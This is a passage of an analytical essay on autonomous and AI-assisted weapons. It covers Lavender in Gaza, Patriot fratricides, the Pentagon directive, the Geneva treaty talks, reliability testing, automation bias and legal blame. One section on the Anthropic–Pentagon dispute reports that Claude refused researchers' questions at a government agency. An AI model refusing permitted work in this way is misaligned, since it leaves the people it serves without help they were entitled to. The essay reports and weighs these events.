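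Developers can measure both kinds of error by testing the classifier on labelled examples that they did not use to train it. This is an advantage over Patriot, whose rate of false labels nobody has published. But the measurements apply only to people like those in the test. A classifier trained on peacetime phone records may misjudge people who have fled their homes and are sharing phones. The measurements also depend on accurate labels. If the labellers counted police officers as fighters, the classifier will learn to do the same, and a test that uses the same labels will count this as correct.

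When the Patriot at Dhahran lost its target in 1991, investigators traced the failure to a number that the computer had truncated. Engineers who investigate a learned classifier's mistake, however, may find only that many small weights added up to a high score for the wrong person. They can retrain the classifier on better examples, but they must then measure its errors again, because the new weights may cause different mistakes.

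### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 two Israeli sister publications, +972 and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza. Their reporting relied on several Israeli intelligence sources, according to Fortune (2024). A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people marked as targets so that the military could follow them to their family homes before attacking, according to an article in The Conversation.

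According to +972's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, and called people in his position a "rubber stamp". The article also claims that the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

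The Israeli military denied that Lavender worked like this. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, according to an article in The Conversation.

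These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Officers can treat a database as a target list if their commanders let them, and a rule about what analysts must do does not show what they did when they were busy. Before the Lavender report, an Israeli intelligence source had told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". But the 20-second figure comes from one unnamed person describing his own practice, and other officers may have taken longer. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

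The 10 percent figure is ambiguous. It most naturally means that one in ten of the people Lavender marked was not a militant. If Lavender marked tens of thousands of people, it wrongly marked thousands of them, though not all of those would have been attacked. But the figure could also mean that Lavender misclassified 10 percent of everyone it assessed, which would be far worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that it assessed a million adults, of whom 30,000 were militants. It would correctly mark 27,000 militants and wrongly mark 97,000 other people, so 78 percent of the names on its list would be wrong.

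Even on the better reading, a 20-second check would do little. An officer working at that rate would approve 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Checking only that each target is male would catch any women among those 18 but none of the men. Hawley described Patriot with a poorly trained crew as a de facto fully automated system. That description would also fit this process, although a person approved every strike.

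Human analysts also make mistakes, so it is fair to judge Lavender against them, but the number of mistakes matters as well as the rate. If analysts working by hand produce 500 targets and get 15 percent wrong, they misidentify 75 people. A tool that produces 10,000 targets and gets only 10 percent wrong misidentifies 1,000. Opinio Juris notes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

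### When speed is worth the risk

The case for speed is much stronger in defence. Suppose 60 attack drones reach a base within four minutes, and an operator needs 20 seconds to approve each shot. One operator can approve only 12 shots in that time, so the base would need either five operators who never chose the same drone or a system that fires by itself. Automatic fire is easier to justify against small, slow drones that look nothing like crewed aircraft, because a friendly drone shot down by mistake has no crew. It is riskier against anything a computer could confuse with a jet. In 2024 the crew of the USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 for a cruise missile, and an automatic system with the same faulty identification equipment might have made the same mistake faster.

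Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the changing pace of war when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The command is still a proposal, with a target date of October 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). Two months after the announcement, its planners issued a memo setting their next deadlines (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

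Attacking forces also want autonomy because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone. In Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets, but the drones could carry on if they lost the signal. According to Tan, Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can choose and attack targets without a link. If every attack needs an operator's approval at the last moment, jamming alone can defeat the weapon. Operators can avoid much of this problem by choosing the target before the link is lost, but only if the target stays where it is.

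The Pentagon also wants to approve equipment faster. In a memorandum on defences against drones, it tells officials to treat approval delays as an operational risk, according to a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The armed services must not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible if officials are strict about what counts as the same use. When the Army put Safeguard's automatic mode into Patriot, for example, a hurried reviewer might have wrongly counted that as the same use.

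None of this does much to justify a 20-second review of a person at home. Some suspects will move or attack before an analyst finishes checking, but most people on a target list do not require a decision within seconds, as an incoming missile does. An army that needs to approve targets that quickly has usually created the time pressure itself, by producing them faster than its staff can examine them.

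### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under Directive 3000.09, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person need not approve every target. A commander might exercise judgement before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. According to Tan, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it last revised the directive. Britain's phrase, "meaningful human control", is no more exact, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that British doctrine qualifies it with "context-appropriate human involvement".

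The directive's more detailed requirements give the phrase some substance:

- The Department must test weapons realistically, against enemies who adapt.
- A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.
- The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement.
- The controls must show clearly which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform.

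The last requirement addresses the confusion over the "ready" order that, on Hawley's account, helped to kill Nathan White in 2003.

Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before it enters service. The directive exempts supervised weapons from this review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target objects rather than people. The exemption reflects the argument that these defences must act quickly, though exempt weapons still need testing. The exemption's weakness is that a weapon meant for missiles can misidentify an aircraft as one, as Patriot did. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

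The directive does not ban any weapon outright, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023). When DefenseScoop (2023) asked how the review process applied to particular weapons, the Pentagon would not discuss it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the reviews are, and they have little evidence of whether the word "appropriate" has ever ruled anything out.

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023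 version is still the latest available.

A revision could settle some difficulties. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Tan asks what happens if the formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That might bring systems like Lavender under the rules, which would be more useful than rewording the requirement for human judgement.

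### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disputed who may set limits on such uses. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude its products from defence contracts.

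Anthropic challenged both decisions in court, arguing that the government was punishing it for speaking out. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the first designation was invalid under its statute and was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system.

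On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers risks from "any person", and that the majority held the government did not have to show malice. The dissenting judge thought malice was required. The majority also took a different view of the motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

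The government's evidence in Washington was about reliability. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this concern reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. But the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

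According to these law firms, neither court decided whether Claude was fit to control a weapon. A spokesperson has since said that the Department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, and the California ruling still stood.

The disagreement partly repeats the one over Patriot. Anthropic's limit on weapons resembles the advice to leave the automatic mode off, and the Pentagon's policy resembles the view that trained crews and responsible commanders can use the system safely. But this time the restriction came from a supplier, not the Army. A commander can switch to automatic fire when a salvo is coming, but a contract applies everywhere, and the company that wrote it can't see the situation the commander faces. The Pentagon also has a reasonable constitutional argument, since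 voters can remove the officials who direct a war but not a company's executives. The White House memorandum adopts this position. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, and it makes commanders accountable for lawful use.

But a use can be lawful without being safe. Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado, killing both men aboard, had acted within their rules. A commander who is held responsible has a reason to be careful, but he still needs test results to know how often a classifier errs where he plans to use it. The supplier may know more than he does about how its model fails. The memorandum orders agencies to test AI systems, but those tests would have to be good enough to replace the supplier's caution, and the results would have to reach the people using the system.

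Anthropic's limit would also have prevented less than one might assume from the argument about it. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not by itself exclude a process like the one reported in Gaza, because a system that suggests targets for a person to approve in 20 seconds is not fully autonomous. Under the memorandum, agencies are to use models from several suppliers, so one company's refusal mainly changes which model the Pentagon buys, whereas a limit that the Pentagon adopted for itself would apply to every supplier's model.

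### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could set limits that bind governments as well as their suppliers. Countries have discussed one for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

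A review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November ended early on 21 November, after an all-night session, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 countries wanted such a treaty, but Russia obstructed the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, according to the Guardian, as relayed by LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for negotiations to finish within a year (Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026)).

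The parties agreed instead that a group of government experts would spend two years drafting an instrument and recommending whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, was less impressed. The new mandate goes further than discussion because it requires the experts to produce a text. But the countries that blocked a binding treaty in November can block one again in 2028, and they have given no sign that they will change their position by then.

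The International Committee of the Red Cross wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Supporters could negotiate a treaty there without consensus, though it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. A ban on weapons that target people could still allow automatic defences against missiles and drones. It would probably not cover Lavender because, even by +972's account, a person made the decision to attack.

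## How much evidence would justify trusting the machine or its operator

Requiring a person to approve every attack is useful only if the person catches the computer's mistakes. If the computer is allowed to fire, it must make few mistakes, so either rule depends on error rates that somebody has to measure. How low those rates must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how rare real threats are.

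### When an alarm justifies a shot

Days after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Clifford Johnson asked in RISKS Digest what odds a commander needs before declaring a radar blip hostile. He thought the odds had to be far better than even, because armed forces exist to protect civilians and should value civilian lives above their own. He also wondered whether any technology could reach such odds in the time available.

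The rule for a Patriot crew also applies here. Firing is better when the probability that the target is hostile is above F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a wrongful attack and M is the loss from a missed threat. The threshold is the same for a weapon that sometimes misses, provided its chance of hitting is the same for friendly and hostile targets.

In the same issue, Steve Philipson mentioned a Second World War fighter pilot who kept well away from Allied ships, whose policy was that shooting down one friendly aircraft was better than losing a ship. Philipson thought the policy was still in force. For a fighter with one man aboard and a ship with 300, the threshold is 1/301, or about 0.3 percent. The Iranian airliner had about 290 people aboard. If a hostile aircraft would have killed 300 sailors, the threshold is 290/590, or 49 percent. If it would have killed 30, the threshold is 91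 percent. The reasoning that justified the policy for fighters therefore counts against applying it near an airport. Giving civilians extra weight, as Johnson wanted, would raise the threshold further.

### Forty-one thousand flights and nine missiles

A crew that sees a hostile label needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which depends on both the computer's accuracy and the number of friendly aircraft flying. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

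The following calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has published Patriot's rate of false labels. Suppose the computer recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over the whole war it would label nine missiles correctly and 4.1 friendly flights as missiles. Only 69 percent of its missile labels (9 out of 13.1) would then be correct, even though it would classify 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly.

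It matters whether the error rate applies to each flight or to each of the millions of observations that the Board thought possible. The second row of the table assumes two million observations, and the last row uses invented figures for a mass attack.

| Situation | Friendly flights or observations | Missiles | False labels | Chance that a hostile label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 war, one error per 10,000 flights | 41,000 | 9 | 4.1 | 69% |
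| 2003 war, one error per 10,000 observations | 2,000,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| The same flights, but no enemy missiles | 41,000 | 0 | 4.1 | 0% |
| Mass attack | 20 | 200 | 0.002 | Over 99.99% |

Air superiority makes a hostile label much less believable. No Iraqi aircraft flew in 2003, so any aircraft that Patriot labelled hostile would have been friendly, however accurate the computer was. Air superiority also lowers M, since fighters can deal with an intruder that the battery lets pass. In a mass attack, however, nearly every alarm is real, and time spent checking one track may let another missile through. A commander with the same computer and crew can therefore reasonably allow automatic fire one night and forbid it the next.

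Whether 69 percent is enough depends on the type of weapon the computer reports. For a ballistic missile that could kill 100 times as many people as a mistaken shot, the threshold is about 1 percent, so 69 percent is ample. If an anti-radiation missile would kill one soldier on average and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, the threshold is 67 percent, which the crew's evidence barely meets.

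Counting only deaths can also mislead, so F has to include the loss of air operations as well as the people aboard. If F counts only deaths, then on the figures in the second row a crew defending a city should fire at every ballistic missile label, although 96 percent of the labels would be false. An air force losing aircraft to its own side at that rate would stop flying.

### What testing can show

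For 99 percent of hostile labels to be correct in a war like the one in 2003, the computer could mislabel no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000.

Showing that errors are so rare takes a very long test. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq). This falls to 5 percent when nq is about 3, so a tester who sees no errors in n trials can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. A thousand flights without a false label would not rule out a rate of three in 1,000, which would have produced 123 false labels in the 2003 war. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 450,000, the army would need about 1.35 million flights without an error.

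That is a lot of flights, but a battery can observe them without firing. Crews could disconnect the launchers, let the computer label ordinary military and civil traffic, and record every mistake. The results would not cover wartime interference, but they would be much better than no published error rate.

It is harder to test whether the system stops real missiles, because there are so few of them. Even if all nine of Patriot's intercepts in 2003 were genuine, nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. (The 3/n shortcut is too crude for so few trials, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

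Airliners have to meet a much stricter target, no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, gives one explanation for this number. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about ten million hours. If each aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, and none of these failures should ever happen, each can have a rate of only about one per billion hours. Thomas calculates that testers would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, around 500,000 years, to be 99 percent confident of meeting that target.

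Two 1993 papers argued that nobody could demonstrate such rates before putting a system into service. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but test budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

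Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

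Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the combined evidence from testing, redundancy and good engineering practice could still fall several orders of magnitude short of some dependability requirements. Society could then deploy a system that fell short with limited confidence in it, refuse to deploy it, or accept a less demanding target. They regarded choosing a lower target as a political decision about acceptable risk.

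Littlewood and Strigini did not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although readers often thought they had. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation resembles the real world and whether it would detect a wrong answer.

### Design methods and service history

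Airliners are much safer than one would expect from these arguments alone. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that testing can rule out only failure rates above one per 10,000 hours. With 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, the world's airliners could then suffer 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes including pilot error, so something besides testing must be keeping the number down.

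Careful design is one likely reason. Standards such as DO-178, which covers aircraft software, require stricter methods for more critical functions. Some engineers have concluded that regulators were right to certify software on this basis, since nobody could prove the billion-hour figure. But it is unclear how much difference the stricter methods make. Thomas cites an evaluation that found no discernible difference in defects between software written to the strictest DO-178 level and software written to lower levels.

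Thomas makes an exception for mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof is much stronger evidence, but it can't show that the specification is safe. Boeing designed MCAS on the 737 MAX to rely on one sensor and to repeat its commands, so a proof that the program followed its design would not have prevented the crashes.

Bishop's own explanation is that a software fault cannot cause another failure once engineers have found it and fixed it in every aircraft. If each failure gives them a probability f of fixing the fault, the fault causes 1/f failures on average. If each failure also has a probability a of causing an accident, the fault causes an average of a/f accidents over the life of the whole fleet. In Bishop's example, f is 0.1 and a is 0.001, so one fault causes an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents. This assumes that the airlines ground the fleet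 during each attempted repair. If they keep flying for the three months a repair takes, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles.

This is a good argument for software whose failures crews can survive, but it depends heavily on *a*, the probability that a failure causes an accident. Two of the three crews known to have faced a false activation of MCAS crashed, and setting *a* to two-thirds instead of 0.001 gives about seven accidents. Bishop thinks that human intervention under stress may reduce the accident rate only tenfold. He also acknowledges that the first people to use a system would bear more of the risk, and that regulators do not currently accept this kind of argument.

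Years of safe operation are also evidence, but Thomas sets three conditions for counting them:

- The system must face the same mix of situations in future.
- Somebody must have detected and recorded every dangerous failure.
- Nobody may have changed the software, unless they can prove that the change does not affect its failure rate.

Patriot's record from 1991 met none of these conditions in 2003. The Army had operated the system without data recorders in the 1991 war, had since changed the software, and was now using it where there were far more friendly aircraft than missiles.

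*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows how evidence from certification and service history can be combined. Suppose that 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have an accident risk of one in ten million per flight, as their makers claim, but 10 percent have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new type faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the certificate is wrong. Safe flights soon reduce that risk, because a type with a one in 100 risk is unlikely to complete many flights without an accident. After 500 safe flights, the risk is about one in 135,000.

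Engineers can also protect the early passengers with a more modest backup argument. If they can show that even a wrongly certified aircraft type would crash no more than once in 10,000 flights, the initial risk falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Independent hardware interlocks would have supported such an argument for the Therac-25.

### Testing the operator

Human errors are usually common enough to show up in a small experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of 80 students that she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, they had to press a button in response to 100 events.

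Half of the students worked from the instruments alone. The others also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the instruments were always right but that the computer was not always right. The computer failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation on six others.

The students with the computer missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 3 percent of the same events. The students with the computer also followed 65 percent of its wrong recommendations, although the instruments contradicted it. They underestimated the computer's reliability, so blind faith does not explain these errors. On average they estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent.

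Still, students who used the computer did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses, while each wrong or missing prompt removed about 0.52, four times as many. As a rough estimate, the computer would have done more harm than good if it had been right less than about 80 percent of the time.

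That estimate assumes that the students would have relied as heavily on a worse computer and that all mistakes are equally serious. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a missile crew. If following a wrong recommendation kills people and a missed prompt only causes a delay, the aid has to be considerably better than 80 percent.

Professional pilots had far more training, but they also followed false messages. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking operators what they would do is therefore a poor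 substitute for testing them.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. Investigators therefore have reason to prefer recorded data to a crew's memory. Making pilots accountable in the experiment had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

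In later experiments with students and professional pilots, automation bias persisted even when a second person joined the crew. Training specifically about the bias reduced the students' errors of omission.

Frequent false alarms can instead make people rely on a system less. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the display gave more false warnings, they obeyed it less and did better at the tracking task. Paying less attention to an unreliable alarm is reasonable if missing a threat would do little harm, but it is dangerous if the threat is a ballistic missile, because firing can be justified even when most alarms are false.

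A human check therefore carries its own risk, since operators will sometimes refuse to fire at a real missile. Suppose a crew stops 35 percent of false labels, the rate at which Skitka's students resisted wrong recommendations. With the 4.1 false labels in the earlier example, the crew would save 1.4 friendly aircraft. If they also refused to fire at 5 percent of the nine missiles, they would let through 0.45 missiles on average. The check would save lives overall only if a missile killed less than about three times as many people as a mistaken shot. On these figures, human approval is worth having against anti-radiation missiles but not against ballistic missiles aimed at crowded places.

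An army could measure how well its crews check the computer with a fairly small trial. If trainers secretly insert 30 false tracks into exercises and the crews approve firing on none of them, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that crews would wrongly approve fewer than one in ten such tracks. The trainers would also have to insert convincing simulated missiles, because otherwise a crew that refused every shot would pass.

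### When person and machine err together

Multiplying the computer's error rate by the operator's shows how often both would be wrong only if their errors are independent. Suppose the computer mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000, and an operator working alone would misjudge 3 percent of flights. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about once in 333,000 flights.

But the operator's error rate matters only when the computer is already wrong, and it may be much higher then. If it rose to 41 percent, as it did among Skitka's students when their computer failed to announce an event, the computer and operator would both be wrong about once in 24,000 flights, nearly 14 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

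Software engineers ran into a similar problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same inputs were probably difficult for all the programmers.

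A reasonable amount of testing also cannot show that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

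Operators may follow a computer's wrong recommendation for several reasons. They may not have looked at the other instruments, may have discounted what they showed, or may have looked without taking it in. An order to check the instruments mainly helps those who did not look. Doctors who read scans with computer help face a related risk. Alberdi et al. (2009) used a case of computer-assisted cancer detection to analyse how such help can lead people to miss things.

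Even perfect attention will not help if the operator and the computer rely on the same faulty data. Suppose that 70 of every 100 false labels come from bad radar data, such as a track created by interference, and the other 30 come from misclassifying good data. An operator who sees only that radar's data will approve all of the first 70. If the operator catches 90 percent of the rest, 73 of the 100 false labels get through. Better training could not bring this below 70, but a different kind of sensor might expose most of the false tracks.

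Trainers who test crews with false tracks therefore have to corrupt the radar data for some of those tracks. If they change only the computer's label and leave an aircraft's true speed and height on the display, they will learn whether crews read the display, but not how crews cope when the speed and height are also wrong.

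## Who was held responsible

In Skitka's experiment, students followed most of the computer's wrong recommendations. If most people in a job would make the same mistake, punishing whoever was on duty will do little to prevent the next one. Yet investigators and newspapers often start with the person nearest the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish describes how an operator can absorb the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the machine's reputation.

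One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

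In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Within days the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's own safety features. The driver had also been looking down and braked too late. Elish argues that operators in such cases get more of the blame than their share of control justifies, without claiming that they did nothing wrong.

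### Autopilots in court

Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame. In an earlier paper on the law, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), she and Tim Hwang found that American courts continued to hold pilots and airlines responsible even as autopilots took over more of the flying.

Airlines and pilots could be liable for an autopilot malfunction or for leaving a working autopilot off. In 1968 a California appeals court reversed a verdict for American Airlines in a case about a passenger hurt when an autopilot malfunctioned. It held that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In 1975 a federal court blamed the pilot of a small aircraft for leaving his autopilot off in the turbulence behind a jet.

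Manufacturers fared better in court. After an airliner flew into a mountain, the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because Bendix, its maker, had put no guard on a switch. In 1962 the court ruled for Bendix because its manual warned of the danger. Another court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer Piper, but the plaintiffs in that case had evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned. A crash usually destroys such evidence, and electronic failures are harder to prove than mechanical ones.

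American rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. FAA guidance for small aircraft requires that a pilot have three seconds to respond to an autopilot malfunction in cruise and one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these times. Elish argues that because an autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot the specified time, only the pilot can have failed if the handover goes wrong.

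This history covers how courts reasoned in only a handful of cases, so it does not show how often pilots were blamed unfairly. In the American Airlines case, the employer faced liability, so an airline can bear the cost even when the public blames its pilots.

### Where the blame went

The Horizon scandal fits Elish's thesis best, because subpostmasters went to prison while the Post Office defended its system. The Chinook case fits less well, since nobody has shown that the software contributed to the crash.

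Companies took more of the blame in other cases. A French appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus over flight 447 in 2026, and Boeing paid for the 737 MAX crashes. Elish treats the Therac-25 as a counterexample to her thesis, because the press blamed the computer. She thinks this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiries. (She puts the delay at nearly two years, but the newspaper report she cites appeared about a year after the first overdose.) The other cases suggest she is right that time matters. For example, news reports concentrated on flight 447's pilots in 2012, 14 years before the appeal court convicted the companies.

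Nobody was punished for the deaths on Iran Air flight 655. The Navy's inquiry praised Aegis and found human error, as Elish would predict, but then excused the people who had made the errors. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the remaining blame fell on Iran, and saw no evidence that Iran's navy could have warned its civil airline within minutes. Central Command also cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. Armed forces may have a reason to protect crews who followed their training, since blaming those crews invites questions about who trained them.

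### The Iran Air families' claims

Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the Vincennes negligently, and the companies that built Aegis for defects in its design. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims without deciding whether either was true (*Koohi v. United States*, Reinhardt, 1992).

Judge Reinhardt rejected the argument that courts can never review military decisions. But people can sue the American government only where Congress has consented, and Congress excluded claims arising from "combatant activities" in "time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt held that a significant armed conflict was enough for the exclusion to apply. He also held that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

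He gave three reasons for the exclusion. First, the threat of liability makes people more careful, and Congress did not want sailors to hesitate in combat. Second, compensating a few victims of negligence would make little sense when each side in a war deliberately harms many others. Third, few Americans would want to punish servicemen for trying to save their own lives.

The companies did not share the government's immunity, but Reinhardt ruled that they owed no duty of care to people the Navy used force against. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Engineers designing a display in peacetime are not under fire, so the worry about hesitation hardly applies to them. Reinhardt also relied on the airliner's failure to communicate its civilian status to the ship, although the airliner had been transmitting a civil code.

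The Center for Constitutional Rights argued in a later case that judges were giving contractors an immunity Congress had chosen not to give them. Its limits were still in dispute in 2023, when the U.S. Department of Justice filed a brief on whether the same exclusion protected a contractor that had directed air traffic at Kabul. Claims by people on the American side can fail too. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a suit over an Osprey aircraft whose engine failed after taking in sand. A court dismissed it under the government contractor defence, which broadly protects companies that build equipment to government-approved specifications.

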